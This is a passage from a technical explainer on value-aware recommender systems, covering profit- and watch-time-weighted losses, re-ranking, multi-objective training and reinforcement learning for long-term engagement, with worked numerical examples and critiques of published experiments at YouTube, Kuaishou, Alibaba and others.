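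Weighting also makes the data less reliable. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is a common measure of how much information weighted data contain. For 99 sales that earned \$1 each and one that earned \$100, it is 3.9, so the model learns about as reliably as from four equally weighted sales. Capping the weights at \$10 raises the figure to 60, but the model then treats the \$100 sale as if it had earned \$10.

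### Watch time at YouTube

A shop knows an item's profit before recommending it, but a video site finds out how long somebody will watch only afterwards, so it has to learn value from its logs. YouTube's ranking model, which Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, did this with a weighted loss. According to the tutorial *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a clicked video has a weight equal to its watch time and an unclicked one has a weight of 1. A passage quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) describes the final ranking objective as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression".

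Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, explain why the method works. Let there be $N$ impressions and $k$ clicks, with watch times $T_i$. The model learns the odds

$$\frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T]}{1-k/N}.$$

If 1,000 impressions lead to 10 clicks and 3,000 seconds of viewing, the odds are $3000/990$, or 3.03, and the true average is 3 seconds per impression. The system can therefore rank videos by their odds alone.

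The approximation depends on clicks being rare. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, plays each recommended video full-screen without waiting for a click. To use YouTube's method there, Zhan and colleagues counted a view as positive if it lasted longer than 60 per cent of all views. With 40 per cent of views positive, the odds are too high to approximate average watch time. They exceed it by a quarter for a video that passes the cutoff in 20 per cent of views, and by 150 per cent for one that passes it in 60 per cent. Multiplying the odds by the estimated chance of falling short of the cutoff corrects this, but the formula still leaves out watch time from views that fall short.

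### The pull towards long videos

People can spend more time on a long video than on a short one, even if they like both equally. In more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou, watch time rose with video length. Over 11 months, the app's impressions also shifted towards longer videos. Zhan and colleagues attribute this shift to a feedback loop in which a recommender trained on watch time shows more long videos, so the next model is trained on a log with even more of them. YouTube's weights add to this, because longer views count for more in training.

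Their correction splits the logged views into groups by video length. Within each group, it replaces each view's watch time with a quantile, the share of views in the group that lasted no longer. One model learns to predict quantiles for all groups, and the system converts its predictions back into seconds.

Suppose that an 18-second view of a 20-second clip is longer than 70 per cent of views of similar clips, and a 40-second view of a five-minute video is longer than only 30 per cent of views of videos in its group. The model trains on the quantiles 0.7 and 0.3, so long views no longer dominate. If it predicts those quantiles for a new user, the system converts them back to 18 and 40 seconds and ranks the long video first. Zhan and colleagues intended this, because they consider the extra time people spend on long videos a real effect. A platform that considers 18 seconds on the clip a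 better sign of interest would have to rank by something other than predicted watch time.

A 24-hour test on Kuaishou, with more than 15 million users in each group, compared both methods with a model that predicted seconds directly. YouTube's weighted loss raised total watch time by 0.184 per cent, and the quantile method raised it by 0.746 per cent. A typical improvement at Kuaishou was about 0.1 per cent. The weighted loss also raised likes by 1 per cent, but the quantile method had no significant effect on likes, so its extra viewing may not have meant that people enjoyed the videos more. One day is too short to show an effect on retention.

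Much of the quantile method's advantage may come from replacing seconds with quantiles, which limits the influence of a few very long views, rather than from accounting for video length. In offline tests, the weighted loss put 64.4 per cent of pairs of a user's videos in the right order of watch time. Predicting quantiles without length groups raised this to 65.6 per cent, about half of the total gain. The best version, with 30 length groups and an extra network component for length, reached 66.9 per cent.

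Other researchers question watch time as a measure of interest. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) criticizes YouTube's model for assuming that interest grows in proportion to time watched, and the quantile method for ignoring how viewing unfolds from moment to moment. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) treats interest as not directly observable and tries to correct watch time for video length and noisy watching. *DADF* (2026) is another framework for correcting watch-time models.

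Newer systems also use YouTube's technique. *ReAlign*, for example, trains a separate weighted logistic regression for each objective and converts each output to odds. It applies hand-set weights to the objectives only when ranking items, so a team can change the weights without retraining.

### A direct comparison with re-ranking

De Biasio and colleagues compared value-based training with re-ranking on three datasets. They kept only users with at least 20 positive interactions. A positive interaction was a purchase on FoodMart and a review of four stars or more on the other two datasets.

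| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, tools and home improvement | 7,039 | 56,365 | 182,379 | Assumed to be 20% of the price |
| FoodMart, supermarket goods | 4,115 | 1,559 | 212,547 | Price minus cost |
| Yelp, restaurants | 1,959 | 9,392 | 58,065 | 1 to 4, from the number of dollar signs |

Their main metric was normalised discounted cumulative value (NDCV), a version of NDCG in which each purchase counts in proportion to its profit. If $x_j$ is 1 when the user bought the item in position $j$ and 0 otherwise, then

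$$\mathrm{NDCV@}k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_j v_j / \log_2(j+1)}{\text{the highest value that any order could reach}},$$

averaged over users. Suppose a customer of the kitchen shop bought the towel, which earns \$2, and the pan, which earns \$8, but not the board. The order towel, board, pan has a sum of $2 + 0 + 8/2 = 6$, out of a possible $8 + 2/1.585 = 9.26$, so its NDCV is 0.65. Swapping the towel and the pan raises it to 0.97. With purchases graded 1 and everything else 0, NDCG is 0.92 for both orders.

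These are the NDCV@10 results for BPR, with the total time each method took to produce predictions on Amazon:

| Method | Amazon | FoodMart | Yelp | Time on Amazon (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.0260 | 0.0164 | 0.1578 | 4.9 |
| Profit-weighted loss | 0.0327 | 0.0215 | 0.1600 | 5.0 |
| Product rule | 0.0035 | 0.0260 | 0.0740 | 31.1 |
| Product rule with a floor | 0.0210 | 0.0249 | 0.0764 | 20.6 |
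| Weighted mix | 0.0181 | 0.0255 | 0.1435 | 30.8 |

On Amazon, the weighted loss raised NDCV by 26 per cent and reduced NDCG by only 5 per cent. On FoodMart, the product rule did best on value and lost less relevance than the weighted loss. The gain on Yelp was smaller than the variation between random splits of the users.

The published experiments covered four kinds of model on three datasets. In six of these 12 cases, the trained method had a higher NDCV@10 than all three re-rankers. These were the six cases that used weighted losses on Amazon and Yelp. At least one re-ranker beat the trained method in all four cases on FoodMart and in the neighbour-based cases on Amazon and Yelp. On Amazon, choosing profitable neighbours cut NDCG from 0.180 to 0.027 and more than halved NDCV. De Biasio nevertheless concludes in *Value-Aware Recommendation*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, that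 the trained methods consistently beat re-ranking.

The product rule's collapse on Amazon is weak evidence about how well-designed re-ranking performs. The rule's NDCG fell from 0.129 to 0.002, so the lists contained almost nothing that customers had bought. De Biasio and colleagues point out that the re-rankers sorted the whole catalogue, which let in expensive items of no interest to the user. Poor calibration probably made this worse, because BPR learns only which of two items should score higher and its scores are not purchase probabilities. The same rule worked on FoodMart, which has a small catalogue and few extreme profits.

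The results for the weighted mix are also odd. The search for the best mix included a weight of 1 on relevance, which reproduces the original ranking, so a well-tuned mix should do about as well as relevance alone. On Amazon, however, its NDCV was 30 per cent lower. The cause seems to be something other than the rule itself, perhaps the tuning.

Weighted training may also have helped for a reason unrelated to profit, by changing the balance between purchases and non-purchases. With matrix factorisation, it raised NDCG as well as NDCV on all three datasets, by 7 per cent on Yelp. An experiment could test this explanation by giving every purchase the average weight.

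The difference in speed would probably disappear in practice. Re-ranking 56,365 items per user added 26 seconds. If the time is proportional to the number of items, re-ranking 500 candidates would add about 0.2 seconds, for a total of 5.2 seconds compared with 5.0. De Biasio and colleagues suggest re-ranking only the most relevant items in future work, and platforms that retrieve candidates first already do this.

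### Training for several goals at once

A company that wants both clicks and sales can train on a weighted sum of losses, one for each goal:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{k} \omega_k \mathcal{L}_k(\theta), \qquad \omega_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \omega_k = 1,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Lin and colleagues (2019), in *A Pareto-Efficient Algorithm for Multiple Objective Optimization in E-Commerce Recommendation*, proposed a way to choose the weights during training. They worked with data from Alibaba's e-commerce business, where the ranking that was best for clicks could be poor for gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of goods sold.

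A solution is Pareto efficient if no other solution improves one goal without making another worse. Suppose one ranker has a click-through rate of 5.0 per cent and generates \$100,000 in daily sales, a second has 4.5 per cent and \$110,000, and a third has 4.4 per cent and \$105,000. The third is inefficient because the second beats it on both measures. Choosing between the other two requires a judgment about what a click is worth.

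At an efficient solution, no small change to the parameters can reduce all the losses at once. If $g_k$ is the gradient of loss $k$, then some set of weights $\omega_k$ makes $\sum_k \omega_k g_k$ equal to zero. At each step, the algorithm finds the weights that bring this sum as close to zero as possible, then uses them to update the model.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are $(3, 1)$ for the click loss and $(-1, 1)$ for the sales loss. Equal weights of 0.5 give a combined gradient of $(1, 1)$. A small step against this gradient reduces the click loss but leaves the sales loss almost unchanged. Weights of 0.25 for clicks and 0.75 for sales give $(0, 1)$, and a small step against this gradient reduces both losses.

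Lin and colleagues' algorithm lets a company set a minimum weight for each goal. Running it with different minimums produces a range of trade-offs to choose from. They treated gross merchandise volume (GMV) as the main goal but worried that losing too many clicks would eventually drive users away. They report that the algorithm beat other methods both offline and online.

Hand-set weights can also produce a Pareto efficient model. Any model that fully minimises a sum of the losses with positive weights is Pareto efficient, since a model that was better on one loss and no worse on the others would have a lower sum. But neural networks rarely reach the true minimum, and fixed weights can miss some efficient trade-offs altogether. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the training losses, so an efficient solution can still lose money if the sales loss is a poor proxy for profit. *Multi-Label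 Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization*, by Amazon researchers, uses similar algorithms with product quality and the likelihood of a purchase as separate goals.

Another approach keeps a single loss but weights each pair of items by how much value depends on their order. *VALOR* (2026) ranks business customers by how much extra revenue a sales contact would bring in. If $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ are the estimates for two customers, the pair's weight is about $\log(1+|\tau_i-\tau_j|)$. Because the loss targets extra revenue, training does not favour customers who would have bought anyway.

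The logarithm greatly reduces the weight of large differences relative to small ones, by an amount that depends on the unit. In dollars, a difference of \$100,000 has only 2.5 times the weight of a difference of \$100. If the company records revenue in thousands of dollars, it has 48 times the weight. The loss is therefore not a direct measure of lost revenue, and a team should test the unit like any other setting.

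### Weighted losses in generative recommenders

Several large recommenders described in 2025 and 2026 are generative, and their loss makes all items compete for a total probability of 1. If $p_i$ is the probability that the next item in the user's log is $i$, a flexible model trained with item weights learns

$$q_i = \frac{v_i p_i}{\sum_j v_j p_j},$$

which is exactly the order of the product rule. If the weights depend on the user's action instead, $q_i$ is proportional to a weighted sum of the actions' probabilities, much like the formula that social networks use to score posts.

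*UniSGR-V2* (2026) gives an impression the lowest weight, and gives increasing weights to a click, an addition to the shopping cart and a purchase. Because impressions count as positive examples, the model can learn to favor products that were shown often but ignored. If an impression has a weight of 1 and a purchase a weight of 20, a product that the old system showed 100 times without a click has a total weight of 100, while one that it showed 10 times and sold twice has a total of 48. The model would generate the ignored product about twice as often. *UniSGR-V2* also has a separate ranking loss for clicks, cart additions and purchases, which can help correct this.

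In advertising, *GPR* uses weights because cheap, rarely shown ads would otherwise dominate training. It normalises the ads' expected revenue and can cap extreme values. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* also gives more weight to users who are worth more to advertisers. This makes a real model's predictions more accurate for lucrative users, possibly at the expense of everyone else. It wouldn't change anyone's recommendations in a sufficiently flexible model, because the weight multiplies all of a user's items equally and cancels out.

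*UniRec* (2026) weights its loss by measures such as GMV and watch time, and adds a second loss that trains the model to score purchased items above clicked ones, and clicked items above those the user only saw. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) trains a separate component to predict clicks, long views, follows and gifts, and uses those predictions to steer the generator as it chooses tokens, without changing the generator's loss. Like a re-ranker, this keeps value separate from relevance, but it acts before the list of candidates is complete.

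### Choosing between a weighted loss and re-ranking

A model trained with a profit-weighted loss reflects the margins at the time of training, so it becomes outdated when they change, whereas a re-ranker uses the new margins immediately. If an item's margin falls from \$8 to \$4, the shop can halve the item's learned odds, but this correction is only right if the model learned the old weight accurately. Tuning also takes more computation, because a team that wants to try five strengths of profit weighting has to train five models.

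A weighted loss is also harder to audit. The model gives each item a single score, so the shop can't tell whether an item ranks highly because the customer wants it or because it earns a lot. To find out, the shop has to train a second model without the weights. It also needs a separate estimate of relevance if it wants a relevance floor.

Weighted training makes more sense at the retrieval stage, which comes before any re-ranking. It also suits outcomes such as watch time, whose value nobody knows in advance. A platform can instead separately predict the chance of a click and the watch time after a click, then multiply the two. This approach is easier to inspect but needs two good models.

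A team that uses both methods has to avoid counting profit twice. If it weights the loss by profit and then multiplies the scores by profit, an item with \$20 of profit gets about 400 times the weight of an item with \$1, instead of 20 times. Before replacing a re-ranker with a weighted loss, the team should compare the two online, with calibrated scores and the same candidates, because the Amazon benchmark included no candidate stage or calibration check.

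## Using reinforcement learning to optimise long-term value

A weighted loss makes a model favour the items that earn most per showing. It accounts for a recommendation's effect on later visits only if someone has already estimated that effect and included it in the weights. Reinforcement learning estimates the effect from data and ranks items by their immediate reward plus expected later rewards.

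### Recommendation as a series of decisions

The usual framework is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The state $s$ is what the system knows about the user at the moment of choice, such as recent views and the time of day.
- The action $a$ is what the system does, usually showing an item or a list.
- The reward $r$ is the number the system receives afterwards, such as minutes watched or profit.
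- The transition $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state will be $s'$. It covers changes in the user's interests and the chance that they never come back.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is what one unit of reward at the next step is worth now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the user's past that still matters. The goal is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. Many methods work through the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected total if the system takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

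$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right], \qquad a' \text{ chosen by } \pi.$$

Take a site that shows one item per visit. Item X earns 1 per visit, and 60 per cent of users return after seeing it. Item Y earns 0.7, and 80 per cent return. If the site keeps showing the same item, with reward $r$ and return probability $q$, the total value satisfies $V = r + \gamma q V$, so

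$$V = \frac{r}{1-\gamma q}.$$

| Discount factor | Total value of X | Total value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (this visit only) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| 0.79 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.50 |

Ranking by reward per visit picks X, but Y is worth more when $\gamma$ exceeds $0.3/0.38$, or about 0.79. This is the same as the customer lifetime value formula with $\gamma = 1/(1+d)$, so a firm would prefer X only if its discount rate $d$ from one visit to the next were above about 27 per cent.

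The site can find this out without trying Y on everyone for months. Suppose it always shows X and uses a $\gamma$ of 0.9, so a return visit is worth 2.17. Showing Y once and X from then on is worth $0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 2.17 = 2.27$, more than 2.17, so the site should switch to Y. In this step, called policy improvement, the site estimates the value of each action under the current policy and then chooses the best one.

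### Pricing clicks and purchases in one reward

The simplest of the systems here changes only the reward and the ranking formula. Pei, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems*, worked at Alibaba, where purchases were rare. Their dataset had 670 million clicks and only 3 million purchases. They therefore priced every action by the purchases it tends to lead to. For item $i$ the reward is

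$$R_i = \sum_x I(x,i)\cdot \mathrm{XVR}_x(i)\cdot \mathrm{price}(i),$$

where $I(x,i)$ is 1 if the user took action $x$ and $\mathrm{XVR}_x(i)$ is the probability that this action ends in a purchase. If 2 per cent of clicks on a \$50 jacket and 10 per cent of additions to the cart lead to a sale, a click earns \$1, a cart addition \$5 and a payment \$50. The main experiments used clicks and payments. On average this counts every sale twice, but it does so for all items alike.

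The policy doesn't choose items directly. For each page of 50 items, it looks at the user, the time and the candidates, then chooses the exponents in a ranking formula:

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \mathrm{ctr}_i^{\,a}\cdot \mathrm{cvr}_i^{\,b}\cdot \mathrm{price}_i^{\,c}.$$

Here ctr is the predicted chance of a click, and cvr is the predicted chance of a purchase after a click. When all three exponents are 1, this is the product rule, with price in place of profit. The policy can raise $c$ for users who tend to buy expensive things.

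Training uses an evolution strategy. The program makes $n$ copies of the policy's parameters $\theta$, adds random noise $\varepsilon_j$ to each copy, measures the reward $F_j$ that each one earns, and moves towards the better copies:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j\,\varepsilon_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. (The article's printed formula omits $\varepsilon_j$, without which every parameter would move by the same amount.)

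In a seven-day online test with millions of users in each group, the method raised gross merchandise value by 6.8 per cent and the click-through rate by 0.3 per cent over a neural network trained with a price-weighted loss. This isn't a clear win over in-objective training, because the network was a weak baseline. The loss weighted items by the logarithm of their price, so a \$100 item counted only twice as much as a \$10 one. The article also wrongly treats sales value as profit.

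The method also did not optimise long-term value, because its training reward covered only a single page of logged behaviour. Pei and colleagues therefore tested a product rule whose exponents adapt to each request. Such a rule may well be useful, but it would pick X over Y.

### Learning from another policy's log

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube used later rewards to train one of the models that retrieve candidates for its ranker. The model's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives a probability to each of millions of videos. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from the 1990s, raises a video's probability in proportion to the reward that followed it, $R_t$. This reward is a total over only the next 4 to 10 hours.

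The log came from older recommenders, whose combined policy was $\beta$. Each example therefore gets a weight, as in inverse propensity scoring:

$$\nabla J \approx \sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\, R_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

YouTube couldn't record $\beta$ directly because several systems had filled the log, so a second output of the network estimated it.

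A small simulation shows the benefit of the weights. Ten items earn rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy shows the worst item most often and the best one least, for an average reward of 4. Without the weights, the new policy shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it, and earns 5.5 on average. This is the same policy that training with a value-weighted loss produces. With the weights, the new policy learns to show the best item every time and earns 10.

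Strictly, the weight should also include the same fraction for every later step in the sequence. But ten fractions that each equal 2 multiply to 1,024, and a few such examples would dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the fraction for the current step and capped it at about 20, which makes training steadier but adds some bias. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, keep several of the later fractions in a music recommender at the Russian company VK. They report a higher expected reward than with one fraction, but this is an offline estimate that relies partly on a model of how listeners respond.

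YouTube's other problem was that REINFORCE learns to pick the single best video, while the page shows many. If the system draws $K$ videos from the policy, a video with probability $\pi$ appears at least once with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Differentiating this gives an extra multiplier for each update:

$$\lambda_K = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}.$$

With $K = 16$, the training update for a video with a probability of 0.1 per cent is multiplied by almost 16. The multiplier falls to about 1 at a probability of 17 per cent and to 0.08 at 30 per cent. Once a video is almost sure to appear, training barely raises its probability any further, so other good videos can gain probability. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that each video's return doesn't depend on the others.

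The live tests ran for several days on a small share of YouTube's users:

| Change | Compared with | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomly varied recommendations in the training data | No such data | +0.07% |
| Weights for the old policy | Examples weighted by reward alone | No significant change |
| Top-K multiplier, $K=16$ | Weights for the old policy | +0.85% |
| Cap on weights raised from about 20 to about 148 | Top-K version | −0.52% |

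The second row comes close to a direct comparison of reinforcement learning with a weighted loss, and viewing time was about the same for both. The correction nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the videos the old model favoured, and users watched 0.53 per cent more videos. Viewing time rose only with the top-K multiplier. These effects can't be added up, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes, because each improvement became part of the control for the next test.

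### Valuing a list item by item

Another way to handle lists is to estimate their value directly, but there are far too many of them. Even 20 items make 1,140 different sets of three. SlateQ, which Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, developed at Google, gets round this by building the value of a list $A$ from the values of its items:

$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i).$$

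$P(i \mid s,A)$ is the chance that the user picks item $i$ from the list $A$, and $\bar Q(s,i)$ is the long-term value if they do. Picking nothing counts as one of the items.

The formula is exact if the user chooses at most one item from each list and if both the reward and the user's next state depend only on the chosen item. The first assumption is realistic for YouTube's homepage, since people watch one video at a time. The second is more doubtful, because a page full of lurid thumbnails may put somebody off even if they click on none of them.

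Suppose a list has room for two of these videos, and the user either chooses one of them or does nothing. The probability of each option is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all three. Doing nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0.

| Video | Appeal | Long-term value if watched | Appeal × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Documentary | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lecture | 1 | 5 | 5 |

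A quick rule picks the two items with the highest products, the documentary and the clip. The user picks the clip 60 per cent of the time and the documentary 20 per cent, for a list value of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.2$. A list with the documentary and the lecture is worth more, $(10+5)/3 = 5$, because the clip takes clicks from the documentary. A linear program can find the best list exactly, but it takes longer. Ie and colleagues found that the quick rule worked well in simulation.

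To learn the item values, the system waits until the user's next visit, when it shows a list $A'$ in state $s'$. It then moves $\bar Q(s,i)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s',A')\,\bar Q(s',j).$$

In one simulation with 20 items, SlateQ produced 6.3 per cent more engagement than random lists. A method that treated each of the 1,140 possible sets of items as a separate action produced 2.2 per cent more than random lists and took about six times as long to train as SlateQ.

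The live test of SlateQ ran for three weeks on YouTube's homepage with a small fraction of users. The control was the production ranker, which scored videos by immediate engagement. SlateQ used the same inputs and network structure, so this comparison isolates the effect of optimising long-term engagement more cleanly than any other test described here. Engagement time rose significantly and stayed higher, but the article shows the size of the gain only in a chart.

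The deployed version, called SARSA, estimated values under the policy that had produced the log and ranked items by those estimates. It was therefore a single step of policy improvement, like the switch from X to Y. Its reward was engagement, so we can't tell from the test whether people were glad of the extra time.

### Training against simulated users

Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, wanted to go further and learn the best policy from a log alone. Their system, FeedRec, was designed for an endless shopping feed. Its reward adds clicks, scrolling and quick returns:

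$$r_t = \omega_1 \cdot \text{clicks} + \omega_2 \cdot \text{items scrolled} + \omega_3 \cdot \frac{b}{\text{days until next visit}},$$

with weights of 1, 0.005 and 0.005, and a constant $b$.

FeedRec uses Q-learning, which trains a network towards the reward plus the network's own estimate of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \;\rightarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Q-learning can fail badly when it is trained on a log. If the network overrates an item that the old system never showed, taking the maximum selects that item, the error spreads to earlier states, and the log has no data to correct it. An ordinary deep Q-network performed best after about 40 rounds of training and then deteriorated quickly. FeedRec adds a second network that simulates users by predicting what they click, how long they stay, whether they leave and when they return. The policy trains on these simulated users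 as well as the log, and its performance stayed stable.

Zou and colleagues did not test FeedRec online. They estimated its performance from 17 days of shopping logs with 471,822 users, training on 15 days and testing on two. They estimated 4.0 clicks per session, compared with 2.3 for the best conventional model, and an average return time of 3.9 days instead of 11.0. But their estimate of the average return time for one conventional model was 18.3 days, when the longest gap in the log was 17. An average can't exceed the maximum, so these figures are not a reliable guide to what real shoppers would have done.

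In another FeedRec experiment, the researchers programmed simulated users to stay longer when their recommendations were more diverse, and the policy learned to recommend diverse items. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show that real users behave this way. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) uses the KuaiSim simulator, which has one component that predicts when a user ends a session and another that predicts the day they return. Both components extrapolate when a new policy shows items the old one didn't.

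Small errors in a simulator can mislead a policy trained in it. Suppose that Y brings back 70 per cent of users in reality but 80 per cent in the simulator. At a discount factor of 0.9, the simulated value of Y is 2.50 and its true value is 1.89. The policy would switch from X to Y and lose 13 per cent of the site's long-term value. YouTube's team considered it unworkable to simulate its users realistically and relied on logs instead.

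### Rewarding a quick return

Kuaishou's retention learner has the most direct long-term objective of these systems. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained it to minimise the time users stay away:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i\right],$$

where $T_i$ is the gap between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next. Its action is a set of eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each predicted response such as watch time, a like or a comment. The app adds up the weighted predictions, as social networks do, and shows the top six videos. Choosing eight numbers is much easier than choosing among millions of videos.

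Return time is a difficult signal to learn from because a user may make dozens of requests in a session, but the system observes only one return time, hours or days later. Discounting every request by 0.95 would reduce the weight of a return time observed 50 requests later to 8 per cent, so Cai and colleagues apply the discount only between sessions. They also give the policy immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, on the grounds that these are associated with faster returns.

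Return times also depend on things other than the videos, such as weekends, news and the user's habits. The system therefore divides each return time by its predicted value, so that a daily user returning after a day doesn't count as a major success. It also trains separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active users would otherwise dominate training.

The online test lasted more than 100 days. The control used weights chosen by the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly tries random sets and keeps the best. By the end, users of the new system opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, and daily active users were up 0.2 per cent. Next-day retention rose by 0.053 per cent and seven-day retention by 0.063 per cent. The article doesn't give the number of users, but it puts the threshold for a significant change in retention at 0.01 per cent. Most of the improvement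 came after day 80, so a month-long test would have missed it.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from looking ahead. The learner adapts its weights to each request, so some of the gain may be due to personalisation if the control used one set of weights for everybody, as such searches usually do. Results from the team's simulator suggest that looking ahead explains only part of the gain. Average return time there fell from 2.036 days with the cross-entropy method to 1.892 with the full system. Counting later sessions, rather than only the next return, accounted for 0.040 days of that drop, a little over a quarter. A policy can also bring people back sooner by changing their preferences, and this reward doesn't distinguish that from serving them better.

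### Reward training in generative recommenders

Most of the newer industrial systems use reinforcement learning in a different way. A generative recommender first learns to predict the next item in the log. Then a method such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) adjusts it. For each user the model generates a group of candidates, and a reward model, usually a trained ranker, scores them. GRPO compares each score $R_j$ with the rest of the group:

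$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

If four candidates have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the last candidate more likely and the first two less likely. *OneMall* (2026), from Kuaishou's shopping business, compares 768 candidates at a time, with a reward that combines clicks, purchases and sales value. It uses this method on 2 per cent of its training traffic and keeps the ordinary next-item loss alongside it.

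This formula has no next state or discount factor. If the reward model predicts only today's clicks and sales, GRPO will optimise only those, and X will beat Y again. Matveev and colleagues make the same objection to OneRec, Kuaishou's generative video recommender, arguing that it learns to match its ranker rather than to maximise long-term reward. OneRec-V2's rewards come from real users and, according to *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), also account for video length. These features make the rewards more trustworthy but don't by themselves extend them beyond the current visit.

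Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning have shown real gains, but most of the improvement comes from other parts of the system. *GenRec* (2026) reports an online test on the homepage of the Chinese retailer JD, with 10 per cent of traffic for each version. The generative model raised clicks by 8.5 per cent and transactions by 7.3 per cent without reinforcement learning, and by 9.5 and 8.7 per cent with it. Supervised training therefore accounted for more than four fifths of each gain.

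A related method produced a similar split on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace. It trains a model on its own recommendations with guidance from several teacher models. In a 15-day test in September and October 2026, *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that the method produced 3.4 per cent more sales value than the existing generative recommender (confidence interval 0.8 to 6.1 per cent). The gain over a traditional recommender was 25.3 per cent, so the existing generative model was already about 21 per cent ahead of the traditional one.

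The extra training does not always improve online results. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a two-week online test of GRPO combined with an ordinary likelihood loss. Some offline reward scores had improved, but the main engagement measures changed by between −0.09 and +0.14 per cent, and none of the changes were significant. The reward model is itself an offline metric, and a policy trained to raise its scores will learn to exploit its errors. A later version, which limited GRPO's updates to examples where the reward model seemed reliable, raised the same measures by 0.27 to 0.43 per cent over eight days.

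GRPO can also damage retrieval. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* finds that it improves the top of the list but makes the model worse at including the user's next item among hundreds of candidates. This is a serious drawback for a model that supplies candidates to a ranker. YouTube had a similar problem in 2018, when a policy trained to find the single best video did worse at filling a page, and setting $K$ back to 1 reduced viewing time by 0.66 per cent. Anyone training a retrieval model with rewards should measure recall at the depth the ranker uses.

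### When reinforcement learning is worth its cost

Looking ahead changes the ranking only if items differ in their effect on later visits. If X and Y both brought back 70 per cent of users, X would be better at every discount factor. A log can also show a difference that doesn't exist. A site that shows Y mainly to loyal users will see most of them return, even if Y has no effect. To measure the effect, the site has to assign X and Y at random. Real differences will be much smaller than 20 percentage points, and detecting a rise from 60 to 60.5 per cent takes about 150,000 users in each group. A company that can't detect such effects in an experiment is unlikely to learn them from a log.

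Even where the effects are real, ordinary supervised learning can capture many of them. The team can label each logged recommendation with the rewards that followed it,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_{t+i},$$

and train a model to predict this sum. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, did this at Pinterest, partly to avoid REINFORCE-style training, which they consider hard to deploy across different parts of the app. The rewards were later actions in the same session, such as downloads and screenshots. The team added the new predictions to the homepage ranker's existing ones and tested the result on 1.5 per cent of traffic for three to four weeks. Sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36 per cent and weekly active users by about 0.1 per cent. (Which early actions deserve a reward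 is a separate question.)

Retention can also improve without any change to the reward. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) gave a video recommender separate components for watch time, shares and new videos. In a seven-day test at Kwai Brazil, with 7 per cent of devices on the new version, the number of users who were still active a week later rose by 0.19 per cent. This gain is of the same order as that from Kuaishou's retention learner, although the two can't be compared directly because the apps and measures differ.

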